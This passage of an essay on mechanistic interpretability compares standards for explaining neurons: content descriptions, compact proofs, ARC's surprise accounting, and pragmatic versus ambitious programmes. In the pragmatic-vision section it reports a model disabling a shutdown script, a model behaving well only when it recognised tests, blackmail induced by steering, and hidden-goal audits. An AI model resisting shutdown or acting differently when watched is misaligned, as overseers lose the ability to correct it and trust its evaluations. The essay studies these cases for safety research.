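I find this persuasive for some neurons but less so as a general account, because it is easy to find links between a neuron's responses after seeing them. Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a few more such steps would connect the Titanic to almost anything. A useful control would be to invent neurons by combining responses from several real ones, and see whether judges find chains of links for those just as readily. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and inneratom-ai (2026), in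 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, has promised a labelling study to test its estimate of how many neurons have one main job.

The label is therefore justified for a particular neuron when someone has that neuron's training history; otherwise, the label is a reason to look for a missing intermediate step.

### The "John" neuron and what neurons write

According to Cammarata, when the Titanic neuron activates on supposedly unrelated text, it is often detecting that the next word will be "boat". The tool that labelled these activations as unrelated had used only the preceding text.

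Shone and Dunlap start with a neuron's output vector, which they read using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input of a system changes each output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to find which concepts a vector inside the model represents. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it gives the words that the neuron makes more likely.

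The "John" neuron is a hard case for descriptions based on input. It activates on some texts about a password-cracking tool and others about a Gospel. Someone who looked only at those texts would probably conclude that the neuron had two unrelated jobs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

Even a much better description of the neuron's inputs would leave out that the neuron writes "John". Suppose the description were "texts about password cracking, and texts about who wrote the Gospels", and it predicted every activation correctly. It would pass the detection test. It would also pass the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues used, because the network itself multiplies the simulated activations by the neuron's output vector. A researcher could undo all of the restorable damage without learning what the neuron writes.

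An output description such as "adds John" has the opposite gap. It predicts that ablating the neuron while it is active will lower the score of "John", but not when the neuron will be active. The model may well produce "John" in a text about John Lennon without this neuron. An explanation needs both descriptions, and *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing groups of components, generates them separately. It prompts a language model once to describe the text that activates a neuron, and again to describe the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

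The operation matters here too. The gate of the "John" neuron is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. A researcher who read the vector without checking the gate could easily and wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is partly due to the architecture, since a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector and so its output can't vary as much as its input. But the result is still informative, because the architecture doesn't prevent that vector from promoting unrelated words such as "John" and "carburettor" together. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

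However, the accuracy of these readings depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average, and built a version that mostly discards those positions. An average can also hide cases in which later layers use the same vector differently in different contexts.

Some practical evidence suggests that the two halves work together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Uninformative descriptions would be unlikely to pick out neurons that could do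 either.

### Fluent descriptions and missing mechanisms

One objection is that a fluent description can predict when a neuron fires without explaining how the neuron computes its output. For example, a neuron that fires on days of the week might detect seven separate words, or it might respond to a general "calendar" signal computed by earlier neurons. The same English phrase would describe both mechanisms equally well, and both would behave the same way on most texts. A mechanist would say that the description only restates the regularity that needs explaining.

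Defenders of the content view can reply that their standard already constrains what a description can say about the mechanism, because it requires predictions on new text. The two versions should respond differently to "the day after Monday" or to an invented eighth day, so a description that predicts such cases correctly has to reflect something about how the neuron works. Tigges and colleagues also do much of what the mechanist asks for when they trace the earlier neurons that drive a response.

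I think this reply is good but incomplete. Two mechanisms can behave the same way on every text anyone tries, and then only examining the weights or intervening on the network will distinguish them. Making the prediction test more demanding doesn't remove the problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from the text alone. They note that this training doesn't explicitly reward text for being faithful or interpretable, although they found that the text became more informative as training went on. In principle, the two models could end up using phrases as a private code. Even a perfectly faithful description of the vector would tell a reader what information the network holds at that point, but not how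 the network computed it.

How much an explanation loses by leaving out the mechanism depends on the component. Nearly everything of interest about the "John" neuron is in its content, but the rescaling neuron is interesting mainly for its mechanism. It lowers every score in proportion, so a list of the words it promotes would be almost useless. A better description might be "activates when the next word is uncertain, and lowers the model's confidence". That states the neuron's content and may even predict its activations well. But a reader would still need the account of the final normalisation layer to understand how a neuron that favours no particular word can change the probability of all of them.

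## The view that an explanation must compress what it explains

Researchers can test a description of a neuron by running the network on new text, but each test covers only one more text. On the strictest view, an explanation should let someone use less computation to work out how well a network or component performs than trying the inputs would take. A complete list of a model's weights is exact but fails this requirement, because finding the model's accuracy from the list still involves running the model.

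### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the demand for compression precise in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer. They trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

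"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" turns an explanation into a proof by giving a procedure that computes a number from a model's weights, then proving that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the procedure on a particular model gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The paper scores the proof by its length, measured roughly by the arithmetic the procedure needs, and by its tightness, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight but very long proof, while the shortest proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%.

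The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so 50 gets about 480 times as much as 45.

Their first short proof uses little of this explanation and relies mainly on the head's output being a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. For example, if the model answers correctly for 10, 10, 50, 20 and for 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also answer correctly for 10, 30, 50, 20, because the combined pull of one 10 and one 30 away from the right answer is halfway between that of two 10s and that of two 30s. This example ignores the order of the numbers, which the proof handles separately. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

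Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, small numbers get little attention, so a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume that the model always receives the worst of them.

| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and separate the model's parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
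| The same, without one averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step in the last row avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the model's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two terms. When the largest number is 40, the terms are 10 and 0, and when it is 60, they are 0 and 10, so the margin is always 10. A proof that takes the worst value of each term separately can only guarantee a margin of 0. But if the researchers know that the second term depends almost entirely on the largest number, they can add its average for each largest number to the first term before looking for the worst case. The proof then guarantees a margin of 10.

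These proofs generally assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the value that would hurt the model's performance most. This is harsher than an ordinary ablation, and it makes the guarantee weak when the explanation is inaccurate. Gross and colleagues confirmed this for proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely, although the trend was modest.

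The description "the head copies what it attends to" is accurate for nearly all inputs, but it did little to shorten the part of the proof about copying, because bounding the effect of the copying still required multiplying out the matrices that perform it. If an explanation must compress what it explains, the label "copies" had not yet explained much.

Errors can also add up. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simpler matrix. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They expect this to be a problem in practice for deeper networks.

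### Numerical integration in place of a case-by-case check

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same standard to an MLP layer in networks that add numbers modulo 59. Even detailed accounts of such networks had left this layer as a black box.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle, with the number a at angle ka, where k is a frequency that sets how often the numbers wrap around the circle. It then averages the points for the two inputs, a and b. The average lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, halfway between them, but identifying the sum requires the angle k(a + b). Ziqian Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every possible input and found that it doubles the angle. This describes what the layer does, but checking it took 59², or 3,481, cases, and it didn't explain how 512 simple neurons could double an angle.

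Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own offset, φᵢ, and that these offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle. They also found that the offset in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φᵢ. Apart from a factor that all neurons with the same frequency share, neuron i adds this to the score of a possible answer c:

wᵢ × ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One can picture each neuron as a rectangle whose width is wᵢ and whose height is the rest of the expression. Adding up many narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve, which in this case is known exactly:

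∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where the integral runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

This leads to a short proof because a rectangle's error depends only on its width, its position and how steep the curve can be. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute-value part. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width 0.1 centred on its offset has an error of at most 0.005. Adding these limits in one pass over the neurons, and allowing for the small errors in the doubled offsets, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

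The bound is loose because the proof can't account for gaps between rectangles cancelling overlaps elsewhere. In the main network, it limits the error to between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, whereas the actual error is 3% to 5%. But any bound below 100% shows that the MLP layer roughly computes the integral on every input, and the researchers obtained this bound without running the layer on any input.

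In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. Across those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies used. For these, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the signal should nearly vanish. But a formula without this fading fitted the network's scores better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues also used the integral to trace the difference to a weaker second signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which supports the correct answer where the main signal fades.

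This is the clearest case of a named operation making an explanation more useful. From the description "integrates numerically", a researcher knows which patterns to look for in the weights and can replace thousands of checks with one sum over the neurons, whereas "doubles the angle" only summarised the layer's outputs.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way a network's parts might interact, including by accident, and that it is hard to prove the absence of a pattern. People who estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros usually treat the digits as random. ARC wants to reason about networks the same way, assuming there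 is no pattern until someone points one out and then revising the estimate.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried this on the task of finding the largest number. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) sets out ARC's current standard, under which an explanation of a trained model is a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A mechanistic estimate is based on the model's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how this differs from sampling with a case like this. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output over 1,024 inputs is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic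 estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing known about the structure links the other 924 inputs to the 100 tested. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimate can't rise to 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

One way to score such an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. If a model's accuracy is about 95%, testing it on 10,000 random inputs typically estimates that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate using as much computation as those tests should be at least as accurate. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, Hilton suggests adding noise to the model's weights and averaging the error over many altered models. This also rules out an "explanation" that only states the original model's accuracy.

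### Counting surprise

The other score, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the model's behaviour remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason. ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, each case is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin flip, which is 1 bit. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This counts as 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate, and it lowers the surprise of each case to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation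 of the other, so one of the two halves is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 one-bit observations about the gates.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton uses this score to define full understanding. Someone fully understands a model if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ candidate models would do as well, selecting it took 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with a total surprise of 200 bits would then probably be missing some pattern.

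By this standard, ARC considers even a lookup table an adequate explanation if the network has memorised a list of unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

However, the count depends on which alternatives one considers. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND was the sole alternative. If any of the 16 possible two-input gates could have been there, it takes 4 bits. The optimisation is also hard to measure. The number of bits needed to store the weights gives only an upper limit on it.

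### Networks that find the second-largest number

Hilton published AlgZoo, a collection of small networks, as test cases for this standard. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of n numbers. Each network reads the list one number at a time, and each of its d neurons updates its activation using the new number and every neuron's previous activation. After the last number, the network scores each of the n positions. It therefore has d weights for reading the numbers, d² for the connections between neurons, and nd for the scores.

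| Neurons (d) | Length of list (n) | Parameters (d + d² + nd) | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

Hilton gives weights for a version of the smallest network that is always right. With activations h₁ and h₂ and a new number x, the updates are:

new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

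The first position's score is h₁ − h₂, and the second's is h₂ − h₁. For the list 3, 5, the activations are 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position, which holds the smaller number. For any two numbers, the first position's score equals the second number minus the first, so this short calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

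The trained version comes close to this. It compares the two numbers with slightly unequal weights, so it makes mistakes only when they are almost equal. Hilton used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which Hilton thinks plausibly matches the optimisation used to select the network.

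Hilton did this by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach soon becomes little better than a lookup table as lists get longer. For the 32-parameter network, the ARC researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between regions. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than for the smallest one.

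In the 432-parameter network, they could identify some operations exactly but couldn't explain the network's accuracy. After rescaling, for example, the neurons numbered 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules:

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

If the list begins 3, 1, 7, then h₂ goes 0, 3, 3 and h₄ goes 3, 0, 4. Their sum goes 3, 3, 7, the largest number so far at each step. Hilton found that three more neurons build on these two to compute related maximums. By a mechanistic standard, this would be real progress because it traces an operation to specific weights. But no one can use it to calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard.

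One reader's comment on the post, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, gives a formula for four of the neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits their activations very well (R² of 0.992), but the commenter only partly understands how the weights produce this behaviour and calls the result "far from a complete explanation by your standards". The formula might already satisfy someone who wanted to know what information these neurons handle.

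### Whether large models are out of reach

An obvious objection is that no explanation of a large model could meet this standard. The largest network in this family that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, whereas language models have billions. Hilton would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, and in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described this kind of target as surprisingly difficult. Explaining the rescaling neuron in this way would require deriving how much it lowers a language model's average loss, without just running the model with and without it.

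Hilton replies that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so researchers who hope to understand language models fully must first be able to explain networks like AlgZoo's. If so, the difficulty of explaining these networks reflects the state of the field as well as the standard.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, also from ARC, describes a way to estimate the average output of an untrained network with random weights without running it. The method computes each layer's statistics, such as averages and correlations, from those of the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

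This is some evidence that estimates from weights can beat sampling, but random networks are an easier case because they contain no learned structure. The method tracks only the simplest statistics, and training can make more complicated ones important. ARC hopes to record these as they arise during training, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way and has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

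Depth is a problem even for random networks. To improve its methods, ARC has since run a contest whose first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that sampling-based methods did better than purely analytic ones. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have come about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, analytic methods kept their advantage up to about 24 layers when each layer had 64 neurons, and beyond 48 layers when each had 1,024.

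Language models present a further difficulty, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what data it receives, such as how often people ask it for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that researchers will have to learn such facts from samples. It considers this acceptable because nothing has shaped the data to look good to developers or to fool them, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so.

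The objection is strong against making full understanding a minimum requirement, since almost nothing would pass, but weaker against using compression to compare explanations. Gross and colleagues could tell that one extra fact about a model doubled the accuracy they could guarantee, although this remained well below the true accuracy. Yip and colleagues could show that they had explained one layer better than their predecessors. Neither result required a full explanation of a large model.

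### Explanations that nobody can read

Another objection is that a short proof or an accurate estimate may mean nothing to a person. ARC accepts this and expects that explanations of large networks could be as long and as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so it wants an algorithm to read them. Hilton therefore describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

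ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, which doesn't require human understanding. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to get a comparable estimate. The calculation works equally well if only a computer can follow why the conditions are independent.

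Researchers who want people to understand explanations can reply that compression usually helps people too. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, and they consider compact proofs promising partly for that reason. They want a systematic way to choose between explanations because researchers have published incompatible accounts of the same networks that perform group multiplication.

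The evidence for this reply is mixed. Gross and colleagues learned from their proofs that one path through the model hardly depends on the last number in the list, because a simplification that ignored that number barely changed the guarantee. But they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Yip and colleagues' work did lead to one, an explanation of why the network's scores don't fade as expected.

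In both projects, people first found an explanation they could understand and then turned it into a proof, so naturally the proofs made sense to them. ARC hopes eventually to have computers search for explanations with the lowest total surprise. That search would not favour concepts people already have, such as integration or copying, so it could find an explanation that scores better than any a person would write, yet a reader might still be unable to tell from it what even one neuron does.

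## The view that the purpose of an explanation sets its standard

An explanation that nobody can read may serve ARC's purpose, but an engineer who has to repair the model couldn't use it. Pragmatists conclude from such cases that judging an explanation requires knowing its purpose. Pluralists keep several general standards but let people with different aims weigh them differently.

### Judging work by tasks

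Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made the pragmatic case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible and was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Later layers compensated for ablations, and the tools for breaking activations into parts left errors that showed no sign of going away. The field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding.

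The team now starts from a goal that would help make future AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. For example, the goal might be to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model.

Anthropic changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, while understanding little of what was happening inside it. In alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector, a direction in activation space, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about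 8%.

More elaborate methods did not beat this vector. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on one of them, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The team scored its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the activations, but it couldn't say what a lower, non-zero error meant for anything it wanted to do. It learned more by testing whether a classifier built from a few interpretable directions would work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted that it would, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows facts about a given person or place.

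The team therefore recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not go on to examine its activations.

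The notebook entry on the rescaling neuron does poorly under this advice. An engineer who wants a less confident model can divide every score by 2 before the softmax, which takes one line of code and no knowledge of the network. The entry would help this engineer only if the neuron did something that constant division doesn't, such as lowering confidence mainly where the model tends to be wrong.

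A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. A single prediction can be enough to test understanding, but Google DeepMind wants one that people can see succeeded without using interpretability concepts. Google DeepMind considers "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" better evidence than "this direction seems to represent awareness of being tested".

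In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has produced few practical advances. One of his examples is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. He says their discovery led to better state space models, a different kind of network from the transformer. If so, engineers improved one architecture using an operation that researchers had identified in another, which a pragmatist should count as a success.

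### Whether success today carries over

Leo Gao defended the older programme that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last for years, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will fail. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that applies to both. Gao also thinks understanding matters most when a model's behaviour alone can't answer a question, such as whether it is scheming.

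The Sonnet experiment illustrates the worry. Subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from recognising tests and so revealed how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. But the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour that the researchers measured. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely. Both explanations fit the rise from 0% to 8%, but a model with no bad tendencies would look misaligned after the subtraction only if the second were right. A developer who plans to use the method on the next model needs to know which explanation is correct.

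Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They say this is why the autoencoder-based classifiers did badly on unfamiliar data, since the training data hadn't determined which directions should generalise.

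Google DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy can fail to match the goal. Its example is a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", but misses strategic deception. The company recommends regularly looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and testing on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, objects that this doesn't tell researchers how they would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The hidden-goal exercise had such a flaw. The researchers' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. Outsiders could spot this because they knew how the exercise had been set up, but they wouldn't have that knowledge about a real hidden goal.

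The pragmatists' main counterargument is that the ambitious goal can't be reached. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, which no person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect answer would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that invalidates it. If Gao would accept answers that are only more robust than current ones, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

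Gao concedes that full understanding has no rigorous definition and may be impossible, but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. They can replace activations with ones simulated from a description, as Tigges and colleagues have since done for single neurons, or use causal scrubbing to test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Every existing method scored zero on the strongest tests that Gao knew of, but methods had improved on weaker tests. A well-known 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison favours the newer work, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret.

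Gao seems right that success on a task needs further justification before anyone extends it to new situations. But Gao's own tests also use existing texts and models, so a high score on them needs further justification too. A mechanistic explanation has the advantage of giving researchers something specific to check. If they know which direction a gate reads, they can test whether a new model still uses that direction for the same thing. If they have only a successful steering vector, they have to repeat the whole evaluation.

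### Several virtues instead of one test

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four accounts of explanation: a Bayesian account, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary, and the nomological account, in which general laws explain events.

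An invented example illustrates what some of these virtues require. A researcher reports that a SwiGLU neuron "gates negation". Its gate opens when a word is negated, as "good" is in "not good". Its other reading vector measures how favourable the word is, and its output vector makes unfavourable continuations more likely. For "not good", the activation is about 9.9, which makes words like "dull" more likely. For "not bad", it is about −9.9, which makes them less likely. Without a negation, the neuron has almost no effect.

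Precision measures how narrow an explanation's predictions are:

Prec(E) = expected value of log P(x | E)

where x is the data and the average assumes that the explanation E is true. For each of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", the neuron could push towards favourable words, towards unfavourable words, or neither way. That makes 81 possible sets of results. If all are equally likely, precision is −log₂ 81, or about −6.3 bits. Someone who knows only the label "gates negation" can expect no push for the first two phrases and some push for the others, but not its direction. Four possibilities remain, so precision is −2 bits. The full description leaves one possibility and has a precision of 0, the maximum. Precision is separate from accuracy, since a precise explanation can be false.

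Unification measures how far an explanation connects observations, beyond what it implies about each one separately:

Unif(E) = expected value of log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose a researcher knows that the neuron treats "not good" and "not bad" as opposites but doesn't know which direction it pushes either one. Each result alone has a probability of ½, but only two of the four combinations are possible. Each of those two has a probability of ½, instead of the ¼ it would have if the results were independent, which gives one bit of unification. The full description scores 0 because it already determines each result separately, so the connection between them adds nothing. A low score therefore needs to be read alongside precision.

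One can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open problem. Description length depends on what the reader already knows. For a reader who knows that every neuron in the model is a SwiGLU neuron, the operation label "gates" adds almost nothing to the description's length or to the reader's knowledge.

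An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose a description of the neuron takes 40 bits and the log of its accuracy is −10 bits, for a score of −50. Adding "except in questions" adds 6 bits to the length and improves the fit by only 2, so the score falls to −54 and the edit isn't worthwhile. Deutsch's example of an explanation that is easy to vary is the myth that winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. One could substitute other gods and keep the same predictions. Such a swap may leave the score unchanged, so the formula captures Deutsch's idea only if small edits are required to lower the score. "Gates negation" is also easy to vary, because if the neuron turned out to ignore "not bad", someone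 could keep the label by saying that it gates only negated praise.

The nomological account goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described explanation as deduction from premises that include a general law. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) recounts the standard objection that, given the sun's angle, one can deduce the length of a shadow from the height of the flagpole, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by treating appeal to general laws as a virtue and separately requiring every explanation to be causal and falsifiable.

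They also value fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation. They count usefulness on later tasks as one form of fruitfulness, so the pragmatists' test becomes one of several criteria. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then use a three-level rubric to rate how well methods take account of each virtue. Grouping similar inputs into clusters compresses a model's behaviour but gives no causal account. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but researchers can keep adding directions without clear justification, and some directions barely affect the output, so the resulting explanations may be easy to vary. Circuit analysis is causal and falsifiable but does badly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time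 and have few laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs do well on many virtues. These ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements of methods, and a poorly rated method can still produce a good explanation.

Comparing explanations by their virtues also does not always leave a single best one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select for both faithfulness and a minimal number of parts.

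### One label, three readers

Suppose the reader of "this neuron gates negation" wants to edit the model so that it reacts less strongly to negated praise. Halving the neuron's activation would reduce its contribution for "not good" from 9.9 to about 5 and barely change its contribution for "good". But it would also weaken the response to "not bad", which the reader could predict from the full description but not from the label. The full description is therefore nearly sufficient, though the reader also needs to know whether anything besides negation opens the gate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing may require researchers to separate each variable from all the others, while steering may need only a group of directions that together contain the concept. A pragmatist would also ask whether changing the prompt works just as well.

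Even the full description, which is an excellent explanation of the neuron, is useless to an auditor looking for deception. When a model writes "I did not delete the logs", the gate opens whether or not the statement is true. If 10 of 100 such denials are false and the neuron is active on all 100, then 10% of the flagged denials are false, the same as in the whole set. Joshi and colleagues list sorting texts into two classes as the task that needs the least separation of variables, so a simple classifier might serve the auditor better. That would be enough for flagging suspicious cases, but not for ruling deception out, because according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an analysis can find one real pathway to a behaviour without finding the others.

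A theorist who wants general principles would put more weight on unification and laws. Saying that the neuron "gates" adds little, since every SwiGLU neuron does so by design. A more interesting claim would be that networks trained to predict text, including those without built-in gates, generally learn a unit that reverses the evaluation of negated words. The theorist might prefer a rough account that fits fifty networks to an exact account of one.

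| Reader's aim | "Gates negation" | Full description | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the model | Too vague | Nearly sufficient | Other inputs that open the gate |
| Detect deception | No use | No use | A signal that separates false denials from true ones |
| Build a general theory | Mostly true by design | One example | Evidence from other networks |

### Whether any label can pass

One objection to this view is that anyone can defend a label by choosing a purpose that suits it. For example, "gates negation" would be a satisfactory label in a catalogue that only sorts neurons by whether they respond to negation.

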